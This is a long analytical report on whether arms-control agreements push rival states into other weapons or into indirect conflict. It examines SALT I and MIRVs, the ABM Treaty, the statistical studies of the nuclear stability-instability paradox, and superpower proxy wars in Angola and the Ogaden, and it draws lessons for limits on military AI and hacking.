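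President Richard Nixon did not let Smith make the proposal. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House offered a MIRV ban, but Kieninger says it designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. The offer would have required inspections on Soviet soil and banned tests, which the Americans had nearly completed and the Soviets had not begun. The Soviet counter-offer suited Moscow just as well, because it would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests. American testing ended that summer. It remains unknown whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze in 1969.

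### What SALT moved and what it permitted

Kieninger writes that SALT I spurred the arms race, but the dates Kieninger gives support a weaker claim, at least for the American side. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, mainly so that American missiles could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The first test took place on 16 August 1968, almost four years before the agreement. Engineers had designed, tested and begun to install MIRVs before the limit existed, so the United States can't have turned to them because of it.

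The cap also removed little. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1968, and an official who handled relations with Congress worried in 1972 about having to tell voters that the Soviets had an active programme and the Americans did not. If the freeze cancelled no American launchers, the displacement ratio is undefined. SALT permitted American MIRVs, and the negotiators missed a chance to stop them, but that does not mean SALT caused them.

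SALT I may have shifted a little American effort into work it did not restrict. Gray cites three "assurances" in the Senate hearings on the agreement. One was a plan to "maximize strategic capabilities within the constraints" of the new treaties, and another promised vigorous research to keep a technological lead. The assurances look like conditions for supporting SALT, and any project that existed only because of them would count as displacement. In 1974 Gray thought the evidence so far suggested that SALT I had encouraged the race in technology, but he conceded that the data were still missing.

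The Soviet case is stronger, because Moscow had been adding launchers quickly and the freeze probably stopped some of that growth. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. With launchers capped, putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious way to keep expanding its arsenal. But the Soviet Union was going to build MIRVs with or without SALT. In 1969 the CIA had already noticed the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, and Smith's agency had predicted that large Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978. The cap may have led the Soviet Union to build more MIRVs, or to build them sooner, but Kieninger's sources are American and can't show by how much.

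Putting several warheads on each missile (MIRVs) gave both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis, even when their forces were equal. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles and has only 100. With three per missile, it needs 67 and has 33 left to threaten cities with. Kissinger said in 1973 that even equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". That year he proposed that Moscow give up MIRV tests on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it had. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused. In private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs each, high enough to allow most of what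 they wanted.

### Choosing where to compete

Nixon and Kissinger deliberately left the gap in SALT I. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage". Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, quotes Defense Secretary Melvin Laird telling Nixon that the country could stay ahead cheaply by making its missiles more accurate.

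Maurer argues that American governments habitually used treaties to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong and steer the rivalry towards those in which the United States was strong. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and the United States then made rapid progress with those. START I, signed in 1991, required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy land-based missiles, a type the United States didn't have.

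Both sides can gain an advantage from the same treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the Washington treaty gave the United States a 10-to-6 lead over Japan in battleships. It also counts the American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific as a substantial advantage for Japan close to home.

If Maurer is right, much of what looks like displacement has a different cause. A government leaves a weapon out of a treaty because it is good at making that weapon and plans to make more. Those plans explain both the gap in the treaty and the later growth, even though the treaty seems to have pushed effort into the weapon. MIRVs fit this pattern well, but cruisers fit it less well because Britain, which built the most, complained about the result.

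The same problem would arise with AI. Maurer recommends that American leaders design any limits on AI and cyber weapons to favour their own strengths. A government with excellent hackers that followed this advice would accept rules on autonomous weapons but not on hacking. Its hacking would probably grow afterwards, but it would probably have grown anyway.

Steering a rivalry is also harder than it looks, because a rival barred by treaty from one contest has every reason to work hard at the next. In June 1972 Kissinger was confident that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the five-year agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Within a year he was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage, because Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads.

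### Missile defence and biological weapons

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at the same summit as SALT I. It allowed each country two sites with interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, and later only one. One side's interceptors and the other side's warheads were complements, since more Soviet interceptors gave the Americans a reason to have more warheads. Smith had argued in 1969 that a freeze on Soviet defences would remove the main justification for MIRVs. A limit on defences could therefore have reduced offensive weapons too, which would make the displacement ratio negative.

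Limiting one weapon eliminates a complementary weapon only if nobody has found another use for the second. Limits on missile defence didn't end MIRVs, because the White House wanted MIRVs for other reasons by then. The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, even noted in 1970 that they would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept a small missile defence.

The ABM Treaty kept missile defences small for decades, but effort continued, most visibly in research on the same technology. Laird promised the Senate a vigorous programme, and the treaty left laboratory work unrestricted and allowed some tests. *The Purposes of Arms Control* found that Laird and Packard accepted low limits mainly because Congress would not pay for a large system. The Senate had approved the first stage in August 1969 only when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a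 way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics were ready. The Reagan administration revived the contest in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences partly in space, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2001. Much of the spending on this competition was postponed, though it would appear to have stopped in a study of the 1970s alone.

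The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, differs from all these treaties because it banned a whole category of weapon. Governments could still do defensive research, but they had no legal biological weapon to build instead, whereas the 1922 treaty had still allowed them to build cruisers. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

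That was cheating on a huge scale, not displacement, because the growth was in the banned weapon itself. The convention covered everything it needed to, but it didn't provide for inspectors.

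## Whether nuclear weapons push rivals into indirect conflict

States put most of the effort displaced by naval and missile treaties into other weapons. The nuclear age offers the longest record for testing whether rivals shift from open force to other methods. Since the Soviet Union acquired the bomb in 1949, several pairs of hostile states have had a very strong reason to avoid open war. If the stability-instability paradox is right, they should have clashed more at lower levels than they would have without nuclear weapons. Political scientists have tested this repeatedly and still disagree.

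### A drop in war that came from an error

Most of the tests use yearly records of pairs of states, which note whether either state threatened, displayed or used force against the other and roughly how many soldiers died. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) used every pair of states in the world. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war were much lower, but they took more risks in lesser disputes, as the paradox predicts. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

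The original analysis estimated that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined it in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They reproduced the published results from the original data and code, but explained on an LSE blog that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million and accounted for nearly all of it. Using data from 1945 to 2000 and methods they considered more appropriate, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less likely to clash at low levels.

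The extra low-level conflict disappeared once Bell and Miller took account of how often two states had clashed before both had the bomb. Sanaei (2021) noted in *A Double-Edged Sword* that rivalry can cause a state to build nuclear weapons, just as nuclear weapons can cause rivalry. Nuclear pairs therefore probably include an unusual number of old enemies. Suppose two enemies clash three times a decade both before and after they get the bomb, while an average pair of states clashes once in 300 years. Comparing the enemies with the average pair would suggest that nuclear weapons multiply clashes by 90, even though these two states clash no more often than they did before.

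Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one of two states had the bomb. They doubted that nuclear states were using it as a shield while they attacked stronger opponents. New nuclear powers seemed instead to take an interest in more of the world, which brought them into disputes with countries they had never fought before. If so, some conflict that looks like a side effect of deterrence comes from growing ambition. But the finding of more low-level conflict may not hold. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) reanalysed the data and found that this result relied heavily on lumping all pairs of states together. It still found that other states start fewer disputes with nuclear ones.

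### Finding a fair comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, showed how misleading this grouping can be. They scored the conflict between each pair of countries in each year from 1954 to 2010. A year without a military dispute scored zero, and fighting and deaths raised the score.

| Nuclear weapons | Pairs of states | Years of data, all pairs | Mean conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
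| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

On these figures, nuclear pairs had 25 times as much conflict on average as non-nuclear pairs, but most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight with or without nuclear weapons. The nuclear average isn't typical of nuclear pairs either, because 25 of the 44, including Britain and France, had no conflict, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54. If the 0.25 is an average over all 1,115 pair-years, India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the conflict between nuclear states, and the five most hostile pairs for about 85 per cent.

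Such small numbers also weaken Bell and Miller's result on war. Those five pairs have only 193 combined years of data. If a pair like these would fight one war a century without nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons halved that rate, the expected number of wars in the data would fall from about two to about one. No statistical test could distinguish that drop from chance, so nuclear weapons may well prevent wars even though nobody can find the effect in the data.

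Early and Asal (2018), in *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, compared only pairs of nuclear states, from 1950 to 2001, to exclude irrelevant countries. They used an index of how far each state could threaten the other's existence. States that could pose such a threat were more willing to use force, especially under the conditions the paradox describes, but this ability did not deter attacks on them. This is better evidence for the paradox than Rauchhaus's, although it shows the effect of having a more destructive nuclear arsenal rather than of having one at all. The states with the biggest arsenals were also the superpowers, whose worldwide interests would have brought them into many conflicts anyway.

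Bailo and Goldsmith instead built artificial comparison pairs, using a method called synthetic control. To study a pair of nuclear-armed states, they combined real pairs in which at most one state had nuclear weapons. They weighted these pairs to match the nuclear pair as closely as possible in the period before both its members had the weapons. The combined pair's later record is an estimate of what would have happened if the two states had not both had nuclear weapons. The matching used 21 characteristics, including trade, alliances, military strength and the distance between capitals.

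| Pair | Both nuclear from | Main ingredients of the comparison | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32%, Nicaragua–Costa Rica 11% | Well above the comparison |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35%, Honduras–El Salvador 12% | Close to the comparison |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29%, Yugoslavia–Turkey 18%, China–Thailand 17% | Below the comparison |

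Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts, and Bailo and Goldsmith doubt even that result. Scholars chose to study this pair because it seemed to fit the paradox, so it can't also serve as an independent test. Bailo and Goldsmith date the start of the Kashmir insurgency to 1987, before Pakistan had the bomb, and a comparison case that combines Egypt, Greece and Nicaragua has no equivalent of Kashmir. On the other hand, their conflict scale shows the kind of change the paradox implies. The increase after 1990 was mainly in how often the two countries fought. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than the Kargil war of 1999, but they came after quiet years, while Kargil came amid frequent clashes.

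The two failures to find an increase aren't decisive. For India and Pakistan, the typical gap between the real and artificial records before 1990 was a little over a third of the normal variation in their conflict. For the other two pairs, it was more than 60 per cent, so a modest increase could easily go unnoticed. The North Korean data also stop after four years.

Bailo and Goldsmith had too little earlier data to build comparisons for the Cold War's main rivals, so they only plotted each pair's conflict over time. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose after 1945, when only the Americans had the bomb, and did not clearly jump again once the Soviets had it too. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union fits the paradox better, since it rose after China's first bomb in 1964, but it subsided after two decades.

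All these tests could also be measuring the wrong kind of conflict. In 2010 a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank a South Korean warship during US-South Korean naval exercises, killing 46 sailors. The record for North Korea and the United States lists this as a use of force answered by a show of force, with no deaths, because all the dead were South Korean. A state that harms its rival's allies, arms its rival's enemies or breaks into its rival's computers can look almost peaceful in such data.

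### Counting proxies and covert action

Atwell and Logan think this omission explains why earlier studies reached mixed results. They expanded the existing data to cover how direct a conflict is as well as how intense, and added an indicator for indirect conflict. In a large sample, pairs of states with nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict.

This is the best statistical support for the view that limits redirect rivalry, but it doesn't establish displacement. "Significantly" means that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and the effect could still be small. The objection that overturned Rauchhaus's low-level result also applies here. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies with worldwide interests, and might have armed each other's opponents just as often without nuclear weapons. The higher rate of indirect conflict between nuclear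 states could therefore be due to their weapons, to their rivalries and wide interests, or to both.

If Bell and Miller are right that pairs of nuclear-armed states fight about as many wars as other pairs, nuclear weapons have removed no direct conflict and the displacement ratio is undefined. The ratio could be substantial if nuclear weapons do prevent wars but the data are too limited to show it. Atwell and Logan's finding is consistent with both possibilities.

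It is also unclear how much this evidence applies to hacking. The Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast included cyber operations, but governments fought through proxies for decades before there were computer networks worth attacking, so older methods must account for most of any long record. A state's habit of arming rebels is only weak evidence that it would respond to a ban on a particular drone by hiring hackers.

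A count of civil wars suggests the opposite. *The Return of Great Power Proxy Wars?* (Jenne and Siroky, 2023) examined armed conflicts between 1975 and 2015 over who would govern a country, and recorded which sides the five permanent members of the UN Security Council took. All five had nuclear weapons throughout.

| What the great powers did | Share of conflict-years |
|---|---|
| Supported the government only | 62% |
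| Stayed out | 18% |
| Supported opposite sides | 11% |
| Supported the opposition only | 8% |

Two-sided proxy wars were rare, and Jenne and Siroky credit nuclear deterrence for this. They argue that a great power usually avoids targeting a government that a nuclear rival protects, because a war between clients could lead to a war between their patrons. If so, nuclear weapons would tend to discourage proxy war along with open war rather than shift rivals from one to the other.

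Jenne and Siroky's figures are compatible with Atwell and Logan's. Suppose nuclear rivals back opposite sides in 11 of every 100 years of civil war, and other pairs of states do so in only one. Proxy war would then be uncommon among nuclear rivals but still 11 times as common as among other pairs. Jenne and Siroky have no non-nuclear powers for comparison, so they can't show what these five would have done without nuclear weapons. They also leave out wars over territory. Their period begins after most of the Vietnam War and includes the two decades after the Cold War, when the great powers had less reason to oppose each other.

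Jenne and Siroky think two-sided proxy wars have become more common since about 2012, mainly in Syria and Ukraine. They expect such wars when rivalry between great powers is intense, and in countries that lie between two blocs. Neither condition involves a new restraint on weapons. Intense rivalry would presumably increase hacking too, whether or not military AI was limited.

Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) addressed this causal problem more directly in *The Shadow of Deterrence*. Conflict short of war may grow because new tools, such as cyber operations, make small-scale aggression more effective, or because an aggressor would like to use more force but is afraid to. Only the second explanation involves displacement. Gannon and colleagues built a model in which the two explanations produce different patterns, then looked for those patterns in Russian activity since the 1990s. They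 concluded that NATO's threat to respond helped hold Russia back.

That is evidence that deterrence can shape how a state competes, in a case that includes hacking. "Part" may be a large or small share, though, and NATO deters Russia with armies and air forces as well as nuclear weapons. Their model also implies that when a government builds up its own hackers and special forces to compete below the level of war, it can make peace more likely but can also provoke its rival into fighting openly.

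### Powell's model

The stability-instability paradox usually links a more stable nuclear balance to more small conflicts. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, reached nearly the opposite result with a model in which a less stable balance makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low ones.

A nuclear-armed challenger chooses how much conventional force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. More force improves its chance of winning if the fighting stays limited, but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The defender then decides whether to respond in a way that raises that risk further. Each side's resolve is the highest risk of all-out nuclear war it would accept to win. The balance is unstable when extra force adds a lot of nuclear risk.

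Instability can encourage small attacks, as an example with invented figures for India and Pakistan shows. Suppose India would accept a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war over Kashmir, while Pakistan, which cares more about Kashmir, would accept 15 per cent. Pakistan can raid Indian territory, and India can respond with a full offensive that would easily defeat Pakistan's army. A raid carries a fifth of the offensive's nuclear risk.

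| Nuclear risk of an Indian offensive | Nuclear risk of a Pakistani raid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | India would respond in full, so Pakistan does not raid |
| 10% | 2% | India would not dare to respond in full, so Pakistan raids |
| 80% | 16% | Even a raid is too dangerous for Pakistan |

Pakistan raids only when the nuclear danger is high enough to stop India and low enough for Pakistan to accept. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, made a similar argument about the real conflict. Kapur argued that if a conventional war were very unlikely to turn nuclear, Pakistan's weapons would do less to deter an Indian counterattack, so stability can't explain Pakistan's boldness. But Kapur accepted that the stability–instability paradox had encouraged Soviet–American violence.

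Bailo and Goldsmith worked out when this logic predicts more conflict than there would have been without nuclear weapons. The prediction is clearest when a weaker state cares more about the dispute than its stronger rival does. When neither side cares much, nuclear danger makes both more careful. India and Pakistan fit the first case, and they fought more. China and India fit the second, because by the 1980s neither cared very much about their border, and they did not fight more. This is weak evidence for the prediction, since their conflict was already close to zero and could hardly fall. North Korea is much weaker than the United States and has more at stake, but the predicted increase did not occur.

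The theory is also vague about what counts as a small conflict. Powell's examples include Kargil, where more than 1,000 soldiers died. In 2022 Andrew Kydd used the theory to argue that the war in Ukraine might not escalate, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used it to warn that the war could widen. *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, objected that no version of the theory clearly separates low, medium and high levels of conflict. Hacking is a much lower level of conflict than Kargil, so a model that explains border wars may not apply to it.

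Even so, Powell's result matters for limits on AI in nuclear command. If keeping humans in control prevented enough accidents to cut the nuclear risk of an Indian offensive from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, India would be willing to launch one, and Pakistan would have to stop raiding. Low-level conflict would fall, as in the exception that Kroenig and Trager noted. But a large attack would look safer to whichever state was strong enough to carry it out.

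Sanaei studied this risk directly, defining it as the chance that someone uses nuclear weapons during a conflict without political leaders' authorisation. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 from a conventional war and to lose 1,000 if it turns nuclear. If the chance of it turning nuclear is 0.5 per cent, the war's expected value is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about 5. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected value is about −10. The same calculation applies to the nuclear state's own leaders, who also want to avoid unauthorised use of their weapons.

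Sanaei therefore expected states with riskier arsenals to face fewer military disputes and to be more reluctant to fight back when disputes occurred. Data on disputes since the Second World War supported both predictions. If they are right, safer command systems would make attackers more willing to start disputes and defenders more willing to fight back. But nobody can observe the risk of unauthorised use, so Sanaei had to estimate it, first with an index of features that should make an arsenal riskier and then with a statistical model. The attacker in Sanaei's theory also has no nuclear weapons, whereas both states have them in the rivalries that matter most for limits on military AI.

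A different model, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, predicts that the nuclear era will have fewer conflicts, but that those that occur may be more decisive and involve more aggressive conventional attacks. One reason to finish a war quickly is to leave less time for an accident.

### Fear of war and agreed rules

These studies examine the effects of having nuclear weapons. None tests what happens when states agree to a limit, and a government that holds back out of fear may behave differently from one that holds back because of an agreement.

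Displacement is more likely under a rule than under fear of escalation, because a government can obey a rule while doing as much as it likes of whatever the rule permits, even if the limit is poorly defined. The Shenzhen understanding, for instance, restrains "major" military operations, so a state could respond with any number of minor ones. Fear of escalation grows with the severity of an attack, so it also discourages attacks well below the level likely to cause escalation.

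But the fear of nuclear war also discourages every kind of open fighting between rivals, not just one use of AI, and it lasts longer than a limit on AI would. A government cannot escape the threat of destruction by giving notice, as Japan did when it left the naval treaties. Intelligence services can therefore spend decades building networks of agents and friendly rebels. A ministry that expects a limit on military AI to last only a few years has less reason to retrain its engineers as hackers.

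An agreement can also give both sides something to lose. If Washington and Beijing value their talks on AI, some officials would argue against a damaging cyberattack because it might put those talks at risk. Mutual fear can make officials cautious too, but it doesn't create cooperation that a government would want to protect.

States often acquire nuclear weapons when relations are bad, which makes the weapons look more provocative than they are. But they often sign limits when relations are improving, and that improvement could hide a shift into indirect conflict. Research on limits that copies the nuclear studies' methods without allowing for this difference could therefore underestimate the shift.

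A closer test would apply Bailo and Goldsmith's method to the signing of a limit instead of the acquisition of nuclear weapons. It would compare hacking between two signatories with hacking in an artificial pair, built from rivals that had signed nothing but had similar records of hacking beforehand. But the Lima statement on military AI is only two years old, and Bailo and Goldsmith were wary of drawing conclusions from even four years of data on North Korea.

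## Proxy wars, covert action and propaganda during détente

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, and they spent much of the decade trying to extend that restraint to the rest of their relationship. Historians call the period from about 1969 to 1979 détente, a French word for an easing of tension. During those years the two governments also armed opposite sides in Angola and then took opposite sides in the Horn of Africa. Many American critics concluded that Moscow was using détente as cover for expansion. If they were right, this is the best historical example of an arms limit moving rivalry out of the arms race altogether.

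### Two readings of the Basic Principles

Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration of twelve principles in Moscow on 29 May 1972, three days after SALT I. *Basic Principles of Relations Between the United States of America* (American Presidency Project) committed them to avoid military confrontations and "always exercise restraint". They recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" was inconsistent with these aims. They also agreed to promote conditions in which no country faced outside interference in its internal affairs.

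Read literally, these promises covered proxy war, covert action and propaganda, and were far broader than any of the five recent limits on military AI. But the declaration defined none of its terms and gave no way to check compliance. Its last principle left each side's earlier obligations to other countries untouched, so both could argue that they were only meeting those obligations. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet side drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it without significant changes, although it obscured the two sides' conflicting interests.

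Kissinger gave the American interpretation of the principles in a 1974 statement (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974). He called them "an aspiration and a yardstick" for judging Soviet behaviour and denied that they were a legal contract. He also called détente "indivisible", meaning that Moscow could not enjoy good relations in one area while challenging the United States in another. He hoped that trade, scientific exchanges and arms control would give Soviet leaders more to lose from a confrontation. In this report's terms, he expected a negative displacement ratio, with restraint in missiles encouraging restraint elsewhere. He also thought an arms race required both governments to stir up hostility at home, which made restraint abroad harder.

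Soviet officials read the same document differently. Arbatov, in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, treated it as a statement of international legal principles. Brezhnev had explained in December 1972 that those principles did not cover the struggle between capitalism and socialism. He said the struggle would continue in economics, politics and ideology, but Moscow would try to steer it away from war, dangerous conflicts and an uncontrolled arms race. In 1976 he added that détente concerned relations between states and could not abolish the class struggle.

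Brezhnev said in 1972 that the struggle would continue. His remark comes close to announcing displacement as a policy, but he did not say that the struggle would grow because of SALT. The commitment to that struggle was also far older than any missile treaty, since Lenin had promised in 1915 to help wars of national liberation.

Arming a faction in Africa afterward was cheating if the declaration forbade indirect competition, as Kissinger believed, but it might have been displacement if the declaration permitted such competition, as Brezhnev believed.

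The United States did not act as though the declaration bound it either. The day after signing it, Nixon flew to Tehran, where the Shah of Iran asked him to help arm Kurdish rebels in Iraq. The CIA began supplying them that summer. Nixon had a reason to agree that was unrelated to limits on missile launchers, because Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in April.

### Angola, 1974–1976

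Portugal's right-wing government collapsed in April 1974, and its successor promptly announced that it would give up the country's African colonies (Imperial & Global Forum, *Myth and Geopolitics from Below*, 2017). Three movements competed to rule Angola. The Soviet Union had backed the Marxist MPLA since its foundation in the 1950s. Zaire supported the FNLA, which also began receiving Chinese aid in 1974. Several neighbouring governments favoured UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi.

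The movements agreed in January 1975 to share power until independence in November. An article republished by Bunk says the CIA resumed covert support for the FNLA less than a week later, and describes growing military and economic aid. Kissinger's papers from June mention only "some political support" for the FNLA's leader in recent months. By either account, the Americans were already involved when the power-sharing agreement broke down.

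President Gerald Ford discussed Angola with the National Security Council on 27 June 1975. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975) and the accompanying briefing memorandum set out the reasons for acting. American companies had invested about $400 million in Angola, mostly in oil, and the navy wanted access to ports in the region. A Soviet-backed victory might unsettle Zaire. Kissinger still described the American interests as "important but by no means vital".

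Saigon had fallen to North Vietnam eight weeks earlier, and another reason given in the memorandum was that helping the MPLA's opponents would show that events in Southeast Asia had not weakened American resolve. Neither the talking points nor the memorandum mentions SALT. According to the US National Security Council (1975) minutes, Ford asked officials to prepare options, and he approved a covert operation in July. Robb (2024), in *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year*, found that domestic politics strongly influenced American policy on Angola.

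This silence about SALT is good evidence against the version of the redirection view in which money or staff from a cancelled missile programme went to the operation, because somebody would probably have recorded the transfer. It is weak evidence against the version based on the stability-instability paradox, which only requires officials to feel safe enough from nuclear war to take risks elsewhere. They could feel that way without thinking about a treaty, and people rarely write down a danger that no longer worries them.

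The CIA also spent only about $32 million on the operation, well under a thousandth of the annual American defence budget, so Ford did not need savings from SALT to pay for it. Permission from Congress was harder to get. The Senate voted to cut off funds for the operation in December 1975, and the House of Representatives agreed in January 1976.

The Soviet move towards military aid in Africa began in the mid-1960s. Soviet development projects had proved expensive and disappointing, while a series of coups had shown how much power African armies held. Training and arming those armies looked like a better way to win allies, and the Soviet military wanted ports and airfields. Portugal's withdrawal then gave Moscow a new opening. In a speech reported in February 1976 by Papers Past's *Brezhnev in buoyant mood*, Brezhnev said that the reason for supporting Angola was intervention by South Africa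 and "imperialist forces". South African troops had invaded the previous autumn, but Soviet arms had arrived well before them.

Moscow may not have made the decision that settled the war. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in Cuban archives, concluded that Fidel Castro decided in November 1975 to send troops without consulting the Soviet Union. Sobers (2019), in *Independence, Intervention, and Internationalism*, argued that the conflict was more than a proxy war because making it international was partly a deliberate strategy by Angolans. South African leaders also used Cold War language for their own purposes, as Imperial & Global Forum points out.

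The timing also supports this conclusion. SALT I had been in force for nearly three years when the war in Angola escalated in 1975. The big changes in the year or so before that were the revolution in Lisbon and the fall of Saigon. A big Soviet and Cuban intervention in southern Africa would have been very unlikely in early 1974, when the missile limits were the same but Portugal still ruled Angola.

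### The Ogaden war, 1977–1978

The second African war began in July 1977, when Somalia, a Soviet ally that Moscow had armed for years, invaded Ethiopia against Soviet wishes. Somalia aimed to take the Ogaden, a desert region where most people are ethnic Somalis. Ethiopia had been an American ally until its emperor fell in 1974, and its new military rulers were turning to Moscow. Soviet leaders tried and failed to keep both countries as allies, then chose Ethiopia, the larger one. By early 1978 they had flown in huge quantities of weapons and more than 10,000 Cuban troops. Somalia withdrew in March.

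Castro toured the region before the war and, according to an East German transcript, told the East German leader Erich Honecker in April 1977 that Africa offered a chance to inflict a heavy defeat on the United States and free the continent from American and Chinese influence. This was clearly great-power rivalry, but his case rested on the opportunity in Africa, and Cuba had no strategic missiles for SALT to limit.

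The best argument for displacement here concerns the American response to Soviet intervention. At his first presidential press conference, Jimmy Carter explicitly rejected linkage, the policy of making progress in one area depend on Soviet conduct in another. Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* argued in 1978 that Carter had accepted the Soviet version of détente, and that Soviet influence was spreading at an alarming rate. If Carter held back from punishing Moscow because doing so would endanger SALT II, the hope of a new limit made intervention in Africa less risky for Moscow. Any intervention that Moscow would otherwise have avoided would count as displacement, even though SALT freed no personnel to carry it out.

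The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was arguing against Carter's policy, and its complaint doesn't show that Soviet leaders chose Ethiopia because they expected SALT to protect them. Moscow could have expected a weak American response even without missile talks, because Somalia was plainly the invader, most African governments opposed changing colonial borders by force, and few Americans wanted another distant war so soon after Vietnam.

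### Covert action before and after 1972

Proxy war and covert action were common long before the superpowers limited their missiles. The CIA helped to overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and both superpowers intervened in the Congo after 1960. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) lists 64 covert American attempts to change a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, most of which began before 1972. Détente therefore can't explain why the United States took up covert regime change, although it could still have affected how often the United States attempted it.

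*Superpower Surrogacy and the Onset and Duration of Civil War* (De Soysa and Vadlamannati, 2018) comes closer to a test because it gives the number of governments with CIA or KGB backing each year. The CIA backed 10 governments in 1947 and 33 in 1973, after which the number fell. If it had kept growing at its average rate up to 1973, it would have reached about 39 in 1980. De Soysa and Vadlamannati attribute the decline to Congress reasserting its authority after Vietnam. The number of governments the KGB backed was fairly flat until the late 1960s, then rose slightly, to 15 in 1980.

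American sponsorship of foreign governments declined while Soviet sponsorship grew, which is roughly what we would expect if arms limits pushed rivalry into other areas. SALT I probably kept the Soviet Union from building some launchers, but it stopped few if any American ones, so Washington had little effort to redirect. However, Soviet sponsorship began growing before SALT I, and the American retreat after Vietnam would have produced the same pattern by leaving Moscow more room.

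The data also cover only support for governments, not rebels, so they count Angola as a KGB-backed country but leave out the CIA's help for UNITA. They don't measure how much aid a government received, so Ethiopia counts the same in a year of ordinary assistance as in a year when Moscow airlifted enough weapons to equip an army.

De Soysa and Vadlamannati used the same data to estimate how sponsorship affected the countries involved. After controlling for income, population, type of government and ethnic divisions, they found that CIA involvement raised the odds of a new civil war by about 67 per cent. For a country with a 3 per cent chance of civil war in a given year, that would mean about 5 per cent. The increase was mainly in countries where the CIA had installed the government. KGB backing had no clear effect in the main analysis.

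The CIA may have been drawn to countries already close to war. To allow for this, de Soysa and Vadlamannati predicted CIA involvement from a country's distance from Washington and the share of its neighbours with KGB-backed governments. They then used these predictions to estimate the effect of CIA involvement on civil war. It still raised the risk, and in this analysis KGB backing did too. The method only works if KGB-backed neighbours affect the risk of war solely by attracting the CIA. Such neighbours could also send weapons and rebels across the border, so the result is less certain than it looks, even though a statistical check found no direct effect.

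De Soysa and Vadlamannati estimate that civil wars in which the CIA backed the government lasted 0.42 times as long as others. This is a reduction of 58 per cent, though they describe it as 42 per cent.

### What ended with the Cold War

Superpower rivalry also affected how civil wars were fought. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, distinguished irregular wars, in which lightly armed rebels avoid direct battle with a stronger army, from wars between evenly matched sides. They found that 66 per cent of civil wars during the Cold War were irregular, compared with 26 per cent after 1991. Both superpowers gave weapons and money to governments and rebels, and Soviet-backed movements in particular made guerrilla warfare much more effective.

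This is strong evidence that great-power rivalry can change wars far away, but weak evidence about the effects of arms limits. The comparison treats the whole Cold War as one period, including more than twenty years before SALT I. The number of ongoing civil wars rose steadily from the late 1950s until the early 1990s, and much of that rise happened because wars began faster than they ended. A jump after SALT I was signed in 1972 would have suggested more strongly that limits pushed rivalry into proxy wars.

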